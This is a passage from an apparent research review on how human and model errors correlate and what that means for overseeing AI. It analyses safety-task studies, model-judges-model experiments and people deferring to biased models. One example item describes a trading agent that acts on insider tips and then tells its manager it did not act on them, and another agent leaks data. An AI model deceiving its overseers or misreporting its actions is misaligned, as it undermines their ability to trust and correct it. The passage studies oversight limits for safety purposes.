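The catch rate was 12.7 ÷ 34.7, or about 37 per cent. With independent errors it would have been 62.5 per cent, because the committees would have done as well on the items the model got wrong as on all the others. The first formula can be rearranged to show how the catch rate depends on the correlation:

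catch rate = (1 − e₂) − φ × √(e₂(1 − e₂) × (1 − e₁) ÷ e₁)

The term (1 − e₁) ÷ e₁ grows as the model improves, so the same correlation lowers the catch rate more for a better model. With φ at 0.2, these committees would catch 49 per cent of the errors made by a model that is wrong on 34.7 per cent of items, but only 20 per cent of those made by a model that is wrong on 5 per cent. The better model would still have fewer uncaught errors, about 4 per 100 items compared with 18.

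For fixed error rates, a higher correlation between human and model errors always means a lower catch rate. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't show that human-like biases hurt oversight. To show that, we need to know how large the correlation is in practice and whether shared biases cause it.

### Overlap on eight kinds of safety task

The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, because a nearly perfect model would leave people little to correct. The error rates therefore don't indicate how often models fail in general. The raters were online workers rather than specialists, and both main models, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, are weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

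On the items held back for testing, people's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, so choosing a second reviewer by accuracy alone would usually have left more of those errors uncorrected.

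Some differences between people and models followed a pattern. For example, people were more cautious than Sonnet on a dataset that asks whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On the shorter tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. When they disagreed about safe tasks, Sonnet was right 15 times and people once. People's caution helped them catch Sonnet's dangerous answers but also led them to reject harmless ones.

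The overlap varied greatly between tasks. The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and reported how often it was right, how often people were right, and how often at least one of the two was right. The last three columns of the table below follow from those figures.

| Task | Model right | People right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this assistant's message deceptive? | 36.9% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 33.5% | 0.52 |
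| Should the robot do this task? | 76.9% | 84.7% | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.37 |
| Which statements about a culture are true? | 61.5% | 71.2% | 18.6% | 11.1% | 0.34 |
| Reasoning puzzles and captions | 40.3% | 39.9% | 43.3% | 35.9% | 0.31 |
| Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 41.0% | 46.1% | 37.9% | 31.8% | 0.25 |
| When should groups be treated differently? | 48.3% | 37.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 0.10 |
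| Is this agent's behaviour suspicious? | 63.8% | 61.0% | 16.2% | 14.1% | 0.09 |
| Facts to look up | 7.9% | 80.4% | 18.3% | 18.1% | 0.02 |

The correlations in the rows on group differences and suspicious agents are rough because they come from only 58 and 105 items. Still, a single figure for human-model correlation would obscure large differences between topics. People would have been nearly independent checkers of this model's facts, but on deception, where developers might most want a human check, they mostly failed on the same items as the model.

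### Assistance and routing

The researchers then tested two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each, in random order and with its top choice unmarked. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those where it had high confidence and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it. The correlations, and the accuracy on items the model got right, are calculated from the study's other figures.

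| | No help, compared with Sonnet | Sonnet's candidate answers | No help, compared with Gemini | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People right where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Catch rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| φ | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The catch rate fell by more than a third with both kinds of help, and people's errors became about as closely tied to the model's as one model's errors were to the other's. Overall accuracy barely changed, so someone who looked only at accuracy could easily be reassured.

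Offering raters alternatives did not solve the problem. On the deception items where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11 per cent of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one. In one item, an assistant had given an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When asked the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included that reading, but two of the three raters who saw them chose the answer that the message was honest.

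The smaller questions were meant to give people the parts where the model had low confidence. But for the questions about cultures, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller ones, so the raters mostly checked its answers instead of supplying their own.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies with different people on each dataset, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. They also compared raters with the model's separate answer to each item, which was not always the answer the rater had seen. They had to correct two faults. On one dataset, the unassisted committees had about seven answers per item and the assisted ones about three, which made the unassisted people look better. On another, a program had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their format. The fall in the catch rate is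 large and appeared with both kinds of help, so I don't expect such faults to explain all of it, but the exact sizes are uncertain.

Another way to use the differences between people's errors and the model's is routing, which means choosing the person's answer or the model's for each item. A perfect router would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 per cent to 78.0 per cent. The researchers tried 260 set-ups and, for each, used the result from whichever routing rule did best on the test items. Even with this selection in its favour, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better single source.

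Most of the routers depended on confidence, which was a weak guide to who was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every right answer gets a higher confidence score than every wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68 and the agreement among human raters 0.64. On 39 unsafe robot tasks where people could have corrected Sonnet, it had given the same wrong answer all five times, so a router that compared consistency kept its answer. Such a router is least likely to pass a task to a person when the model is consistently wrong.

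### Relying on a model of unknown quality

Those routers could learn from items with known answers, but people often have to decide how much to trust a model before they have seen how well it does on their problem. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) work out when people in this position can be sure of gaining from the model's advice.

In the basic version of the problem, a person and a model each make a noisy estimate of some quantity. The person knows how good their own estimates are and can see how they vary with the model's. They don't know how closely the model's estimates track the truth, and are willing to assume only a minimum. They want a rule for combining the two estimates that never does worse than ignoring the model, and sometimes does better, as long as the model meets that minimum.

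If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a rule always exists, provided the minimum is above zero. The person first subtracts the part of the model's estimate that they could have predicted from their own. What remains is new information, and they can safely move their estimate a little in its direction. If the errors may be positively correlated, the rule exists only if

γ < δ × u

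where γ is the largest covariance the two errors might have, δ is the smallest covariance the model's estimates might have with the truth, and u is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's own estimates leave unexplained. (Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, like correlation, but in their original units.)

Suppose a cost estimator leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained and assumes that δ is at least 0.4. The estimator can be sure of a gain only if the errors' covariance is below 0.1. Under the same assumption, a worse estimator, who leaves half the variation unexplained, can be sure of a gain if the covariance is below 0.2. When the errors are positively correlated, a benefit is therefore guaranteed only if the model is good or the person is bad, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation.

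This condition is strict because it requires a guarantee. Someone who knew exactly how the model's errors related to their own could benefit from any new information in its estimates, even if the errors were highly correlated. Testing a model on cases with known answers can therefore help a reviewer more than a small improvement in the model would.

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models from 2025. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

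The figure of 0.96 is probably weak evidence of shared bias. A forecast's error is normally the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and outcomes are partly unpredictable, so two forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they don't share a bias. Suppose one person always gives a fair coin a 45 per cent chance of heads and another always gives it 55. Both are far too low whenever it lands heads and far too high whenever it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 1, even though their biases are opposite. The raw scores are also odd. For probabilities, answering 50 per cent every time gives a mean squared error of 0.25, which is much better than the 0.51 for the human forecasts and the 0.45 for the model's. The figure of 0.22 is easier to take at face value.

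Prompts that asked the model to think differently from people mostly failed to make the correlation negative. The exception was in the survey experiments, where telling the model to argue against the usual view moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. This made the model's forecasts less accurate, but combining them with the human forecast slightly reduced the mean squared error, from 0.0052 for the human forecast alone to 0.0049. The less accurate adviser was more useful because its errors were different, as in the choice between Gemini and the human committees.

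### When the reviewer is another model

Developers increasingly use models to check other models, partly because there are too many answers for people to read. The correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that checking by another model gives less protection than a human check of similar accuracy. Two larger studies found similar overlap across many more models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More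 accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

Shared mistakes affect a model that judges other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It marks a wrong answer as right when both models make the same mistake, and a right answer as wrong when only the judge is mistaken. As a result, the judges that Kim and colleagues tested overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Many plans for overseeing advanced AI would have a weaker model check a stronger one, and the judge's scores would then understate the stronger model's lead.

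Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right, independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35, or a little over 0.4. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just the option it chooses.

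Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small model from its own family to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

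Similarity between models also mattered when one was trained on another's answers. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, a stronger model improved more when the weaker model that taught it made mistakes less like its own. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither compared models with people. But they suggest that a panel of leading models from different companies is less independent than the variety of companies would lead one to expect.

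### Photographs and diagnoses

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether 136 people and four models could tell real photographs from synthetic ones. The images were of the kind that turn up in small legal disputes, such as a dented car or spoiled food. Across images, each model's right and wrong answers correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 with people's, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

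Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8 per cent of images, and the majority of both groups was wrong on 15.2 per cent. A majority vote among people would therefore have caught about 55 per cent of the mistakes made by most models. Adding more models helped much less. All four models missed the same 38.8 per cent of the synthetic images, whereas four models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would all have missed about 10 per cent.

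The models' shared misses came largely from their very high threshold for labeling an image synthetic, which also kept them from mislabeling any real photographs. Yet when Tan and colleagues used the models' confidence to rank images by how synthetic they looked, three of the four models ranked them better than people did. People mistook real images for synthetic ones and synthetic images for real ones, and they often relied on everyday knowledge. One person judged a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes to be synthetic because nobody would plate burnt food like that, while all four models labeled it real and cited its natural textures.

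*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a study by Zöller and colleagues in which doctors and language models received the same 2,133 written medical cases. Doctors' mistakes differed more from models' mistakes than the models' mistakes differed from one another. This matches the pattern in the safety and photograph studies. But the finding is relative, so a hospital can't tell from it how many of a model's errors its own doctors would catch.

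Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure the overlap on their own patients before adopting a model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong on 9.5 per cent, the model on 7.5 per cent and both on 1.5 per cent. Shared errors are about twice as common as the 0.71 per cent expected if the errors were independent. The formula above gives a φ of only 0.10, which sounds negligible, and the doctors still catch 80 per cent of the model's errors. For rare errors, the number of shared mistakes is easier to interpret than the correlation.

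Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest accepting a model only if shared errors stay below 1.2 times the number expected from independence, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. At these error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many diagnoses against a reliable answer, particularly if they had to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changed the model.

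An audit that tests doctors and models separately can also miss what happens when they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model listed every diagnosis the doctor listed in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first. These figures are rough because they come from a later analysis of 58 cases, but they show that overlap can come from the model copying the person as well as from the person copying the model.

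Occasionally, people's and models' mistakes hardly overlap. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked management experts and specially trained models to guess which of four tiers of journal had published a research idea. The experts' majority vote, the models, or both were right on 77.5 per cent of 89 ideas. If the models were as accurate on these 89 as on the full set of 120, independent errors would have given 77 per cent. But the experts' vote was right only 41.6 per cent of the time, and individual experts barely agreed with one another. An expert whose errors are mostly noise will make different mistakes from a model, but that doesn't make the expert a good reviewer.

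### Hard items, wrong labels and shared biases

People and models may make correlated errors simply because the same items are hard for both, so a positive correlation does not show that they share a bias. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained that if some inputs are harder than others, even very different systems will tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Similarly, in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

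Differences in item difficulty alone could produce the overlap in errors between Sonnet and the human committees. Suppose each judge has a 6 per cent chance of being wrong on half the items and a 66 per cent chance on the other half, and that the two judges' errors are independent on any given item. Each judge is then wrong on 36 per cent of items, and both are wrong on (0.06² + 0.66²) ÷ 2, or 22 per cent, which is what the study found. Across all the items, the judges' errors would have a correlation of about 0.4, even though they are independent on each item.

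Difficulty alone cannot explain all the shared mistakes on yes-or-no questions, however. Two judges with no idea of the answers, guessing independently, would both be wrong on 25 per cent of items. But people and Qwen3.5-9B were both wrong on 46 per cent of the deception items, and on 38 per cent of those about which of two replies a user preferred. Either something led both to the same wrong answers, or the answer key was wrong.

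The answer key itself may be wrong on some items. For the reply preferences, it counts as right whichever reply the person in the original conversation chose, but the raters and models saw only part of that conversation. In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager that it had "not acted directly" on them. The key marks this as honest because the agent's report mentions the tips, but many careful readers would disagree. The researchers also found an item marked as an example of people trusting the model too much, but the agent in it had in fact leaked the data that the model described.

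A few wrong labels in the answer key can make two judges' errors look correlated when they are independent. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no items, with independent errors, and the key is wrong on 5 per cent. On most of the mislabelled items, both judges are right but are marked wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong on 14 per cent of items, and both appear to be wrong together on 5 per cent, which gives a correlation of 0.25. Each judge appears to catch 64 per cent of the other's errors, although the true figure is 90 per cent. The safety study required datasets to have at least 90 per cent accurate labels, so up to 10 per cent could be wrong, twice the rate in this example.

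The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the items are hard, reviewers need more time, expertise or evidence. If the labels are wrong, the oversight may be better than it looks. If a shared bias is the cause, more time may not help, and reviewers need to work without whatever triggers the bias. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this last case, in the form of systematic errors in judging alignment research.

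Whether both judges give the same wrong answer is one clue, because difficulty makes both likely to be wrong but doesn't by itself make them choose the same mistake. The 33 per cent baseline for such agreement in the study by Kim and colleagues is probably too low, though, because exam writers try to include tempting wrong options. If 70 per cent of wrong answers go to one option, 20 per cent to another and 10 per cent to the third, independent judges who both err will agree 54 per cent of the time, not far below the 60 per cent observed. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why better models resemble each other more.

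Stronger evidence would be people and models giving the same wrong answer on items where a known bias predicts it, but not on matched items without the trigger. An experimenter could test this with the earlier wiring example by including the irrelevant car park in the request for half the models and half the managers, in all four combinations. If wiring is simply hard to estimate, managers should catch the same share of the model's errors whether or not they see the car park. If the shared anchor causes them to miss errors, the catch rate should be lowest when both the manager and the model see the car park, and should rise when only the model does.

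None of these overlap studies varied a trigger in this way. The closest evidence is the logic experiment by Eisape and colleagues, in which people and PaLM 2 models made similar mistakes. The correct answers followed from logic, so errors in the answer key could not explain the similarity. But PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and the experiment did not test whether people would have noticed the models' mistakes.

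## What happens when people decide with a biased model

Most people who check a model's work see its answer before they settle on their own, which can change what they think. They may correct the model's bias, but they may also adopt it or add to it. In the study of safety tasks, help from a model lowered people's catch rate by more than a third.

### Deference, adoption and addition

Studies often report that people "follow" a biased model, but this can happen in three ways. One is deference, which means accepting an answer simply because a model produced it. In the wiring example, the right answer is $600,000, but the model says $500,000 because the request mentions a car park. A manager who defers to the model would accept $500,000, and would have accepted $700,000 just as readily.

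Suppose instead that the manager has worked with the model for months, and that the manager's own estimates, made before seeing the model's, now also drift towards whatever number the request mentions. The manager has then adopted the model's bias.

In the case of addition, the manager was already biased, because they had also read about the car park. To them, $500,000 seems about right, so they accept it more readily than a figure that is equally wrong in the other direction. Together, the two biases may even produce a worse estimate than either would alone.

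Each effect needs a different experiment. To measure deference, researchers can give people wrong answers that nobody would reach unaided. To measure adoption, they have to remove the model, or ask for people's answers before showing the model's, and see whether the error persists. To measure addition, they have to test people who already have a bias, comparing a model that shares it with one that has an equally large bias in the opposite direction. Addition matters most to the dispute about human-like errors, because people can defer to a model or adopt its errors even if those errors are nothing like their own.

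### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested whether people can find the errors of a model they know is usually right. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions with two options. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants would not know the answers. Participants guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers had already tested the model on every question, and gave each person three it had got right and one it had got wrong.

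People answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly before the conversation and 71 per cent after it. The model alone scored 75 per cent. People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. On average, someone who initially gave that answer a 50 per cent probability would have ended up at about 82 per cent when it was right and 69 per cent when it was wrong.

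People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, or 37.5 per cent. But their overall accuracy implies that they also gave wrong answers to roughly 100 questions that the model got right. So when their final answer differed from the model's, they were right only about four times in ten.

Some of those disagreements arose because the model changed its answer. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the right one during the conversation, and it presumably sometimes did the reverse. In another 40, people noticed that the model's replies contradicted each other, or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. Neither method would work on a model with a steady bias, which would give the same wrong answer each time.

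Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer, from 50 per cent to about 74 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they corrected more of the model's errors. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. The probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average, probably because the model is right three times in four, so the harm from doubting its correct answers outweighs the benefit from doubting its wrong ones.

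### Research that confirms a wrong answer

The participants in that study could consult only the model and spent about seven minutes on each question. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, paying $17.50 per question. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched each question on the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into. Accuracy was 74 per cent without the list and 73 per cent with it, close to GPT-4's own 75 per cent. Experts judged only about 40 per cent of the suggested points likely to help.

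After doing their own research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. Someone who finds a web page that supports one step of the model's argument may take the page as support for the conclusion.

This is plausible, but a hard question with a tempting wrong option could also mislead someone who searched with an open mind. To rule that out, researchers would need a comparison group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. The study included ten such people, which is too few to tell.

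The ten people who worked without GPT-4's answers averaged 73 per cent, the same as those who saw them, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the answers may therefore have moved people's scores closer to GPT-4's own, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. But the ten were not part of the randomised experiment, so they may have differed in other ways.

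These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone, on both factual exam questions and reading comprehension. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer to a factual question and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

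Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model would get 70 per cent of the other 70 right. Together they score 79 (30 + 49), even though the person found no flaws in the model's reasoning. If a later model already answers those 30 questions correctly, the person no longer raises the score.

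Conversation length is weak evidence for this explanation, since people also tend to talk longer about harder questions. Length had no clear relationship with accuracy on reading comprehension, so the explanation may account for the original result only on factual questions.

### Accepting answers that are nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people defer to a model. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

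In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When no money was at stake, people without the model answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for people with it. The model must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

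In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people who had no model and 75.9 for people who had one. The second figure is about two and a half times the first, a larger increase than the "nearly doubled" in the paper's abstract.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the second experiment, this reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the model from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised their accuracy from 10 to 17 per cent, but they still declined to answer only 2 per cent of the questions. In the third experiment, a reminder of the payment appeared before every question. People with the model declined to answer 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had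 predicted that the model would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in three experiments.

In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions when they saw the model's answer, compared with 35 per cent when they did not. A model's advice can therefore have this effect even when people do not ask for it.

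Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was bad. But participants did not know how bad it was. With a gain or loss of 10 cents, someone who thinks an answer has a probability p of being right can expect to earn

10 cents × (2p − 1)

by giving it, which is more than nothing whenever p is above 50 per cent. People who are used to chatbots that are usually right would be sensible to answer. Even on these questions, newer models such as GPT-5.5 were often right. The experiments are better evidence that people can't easily tell from an answer that a model has made it up. They also isolate deference, because an invented hairstyle or uniform doesn't match any bias that people had beforehand.

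Shaw and Nave tested whether people defer to a chatbot on puzzles where people have a bias of their own, because each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes their three experiments with 1,372 people. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot gave right or wrong advice. In the first experiment, people working alone got about 46 per cent of the puzzles right. With access to the chatbot, they got 71 per cent right when its advice was correct and about 31 per cent when it was wrong.

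People who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice more than 90 per cent of the time and its wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. Following wrong advice is enough to explain most of the fall in accuracy. If people consult a wrong chatbot on half the puzzles and copy it 80 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of their answers will be wrong answers copied from it. If they get 46 per cent of the rest right, they will score about 28 per cent overall, close to the 31 per cent observed.

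In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents for a right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent. People can therefore scrutinise a model more when they have a reason to, but these participants still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

### When deference pays

People who defer to a better judge will usually be right more often. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Working together tended to make decisions less accurate but improve created content. The combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and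 better than either alone when the people were better.

The review's standard is a strict one, because a person can benefit from a model and still do worse than the model alone. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people gained 16 percentage points from talking to the model but finished 4 points below it. The following sum shows where those 4 points went:

accuracy together = model's accuracy + errors that people correct − right answers that they spoil

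People corrected the model's wrong answers on about 9 per cent of all questions and changed its right answers to wrong ones on about 13 per cent. As a result, they got 71 per cent of the questions right, compared with the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting every answer.

A more accurate model makes this problem worse if people keep the same habits. Suppose they still correct 37.5 per cent of the model's errors and spoil 18 per cent of its right answers, but the model is now right 95 per cent of the time. In every 100 answers they correct about 2 and spoil about 17, so their joint accuracy falls to about 80 per cent. People would presumably trust such a model more and overrule it less often, but to match the model's accuracy on its own, they could spoil no more than about 2 per cent of its right answers.

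Average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, however, because a reviewer who accepts everything from this model scores 95 per cent without catching any errors. At these rates, overruling the model is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about nine times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer. That is unlikely in proofreading, but it may well be true of a test for dangerous behaviour, where a false alarm leads to a second look and a missed error could lead to an unsafe release.

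### Biases that remain when the model is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) gave early evidence that people may do more than defer to a biased model, and may not go back to their own judgement once it is gone. Vicente and Matute invented a disease and a diagnostic AI, and asked people to sort pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was right on 50 of 60 pictures, but wrong on all ten that had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones.

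In their second experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendations got 35 per cent of those ten pictures wrong, compared with 6 per cent for people without it. The first group then worked without the AI and still got 18 per cent of new pictures of the same kind wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the second group. The first group also leaned in the AI's direction on pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never assessed.

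The third experiment gave a stronger result. People who started with the AI got 37 per cent of the critical pictures wrong while it was on and 33 per cent after it was turned off. Doing the task alone first did not protect the other participants, whose error rate rose from 7 per cent to 37 per cent when the AI came on. About 81 per cent of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

People who had never used the AI rarely made the error, so the error in these experiments can be attributed to the AI rather than to a bias people already had. But the bias was simple and easy to pick up, and the second phase followed immediately, so the results can't show how long an adopted bias would last.

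Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task with 175 students. They told one group that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told a second that 80 per cent were right, and gave a third no figure. While the AI was on, the groups got 13, 20 and 29 per cent of the critical pictures wrong, respectively. After the AI was turned off, they got 7, 13 and 19 per cent wrong, but these differences were not statistically significant.

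The students who received no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22 per cent when the true rate was 17 per cent, yet they followed its wrong advice the most.

### From people to a machine and back

In those experiments, the researchers invented the AI's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used a bias that a machine had learned from people. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on those answers classified the groups as sad 65 per cent of the time.

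The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. If labels are random except that 53 per cent say "sad", a program can match them best by always saying "sad". A network trained on labels like this did that. When the labels had the same lean of 3 percentage points towards "sad" but were otherwise correct, the network leaned by only 3 points.

New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they said "sad" 50 per cent of the time. Their initial answers were "sad" 51 per cent of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had adopted its bias and were not just copying its answers.

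People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant change, partly because those people were less biased than the network and partly because participants believed the answers came from people. When Glickman and Sharot labelled human answers as coming from an AI, participants' share of "sad" answers rose from 49 to 55 per cent.

In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and a biased algorithm gave answers about 25 points too high. People's own estimates rose by 2 points over 30 trials, about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias, and by 5 points in a longer follow-up, about a fifth of it.

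People can learn good judgement from a machine in the same way. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large. Reviewers who are asked whether a biased model has affected them may therefore underestimate its influence.

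Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that these shifts enter the data for later models, so that biases compound. Glickman and Sharot's experiment supports the first half of this argument, because they followed a bias from people to a network and on to other people. But they did not train a second network on the altered judgements, so they did not test whether the bias grows from one model to the next.

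### Evidence from clinicians

Research cited by Vicente and Matute suggests that doctors are vulnerable too, even though they have training and responsibilities that students and online workers lack. Vicente and Matute report that wrong recommendations made clinicians' decisions less accurate in a study of antidepressant prescribing. In another study, by Adam and colleagues, biased advice on how to respond to mental health emergencies strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, while people who received no advice made unbiased decisions.

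Both studies tested decisions people made while they could see the advice, so they are evidence of deference. The nearest clinical example of adoption is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute describe in their 2026 paper. A group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A single case study can't show how often this happens, or whether it makes care better or worse.

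### Do like biases add up?

The most useful experiment on whether a model's bias adds to people's own is about hiring, because it compared a bias that matches a common stereotype with the opposite bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people who screened job applicants. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone picked them. Every remaining choice therefore contained either two White candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse.

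The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models and set the extreme level themselves. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, where the stereotype favours White candidates.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Share of people's choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
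| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias, with the stereotype | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias, against the stereotype | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias, with the stereotype | 100% | 90% |
| Extreme bias, against the stereotype | 0% | 9% |

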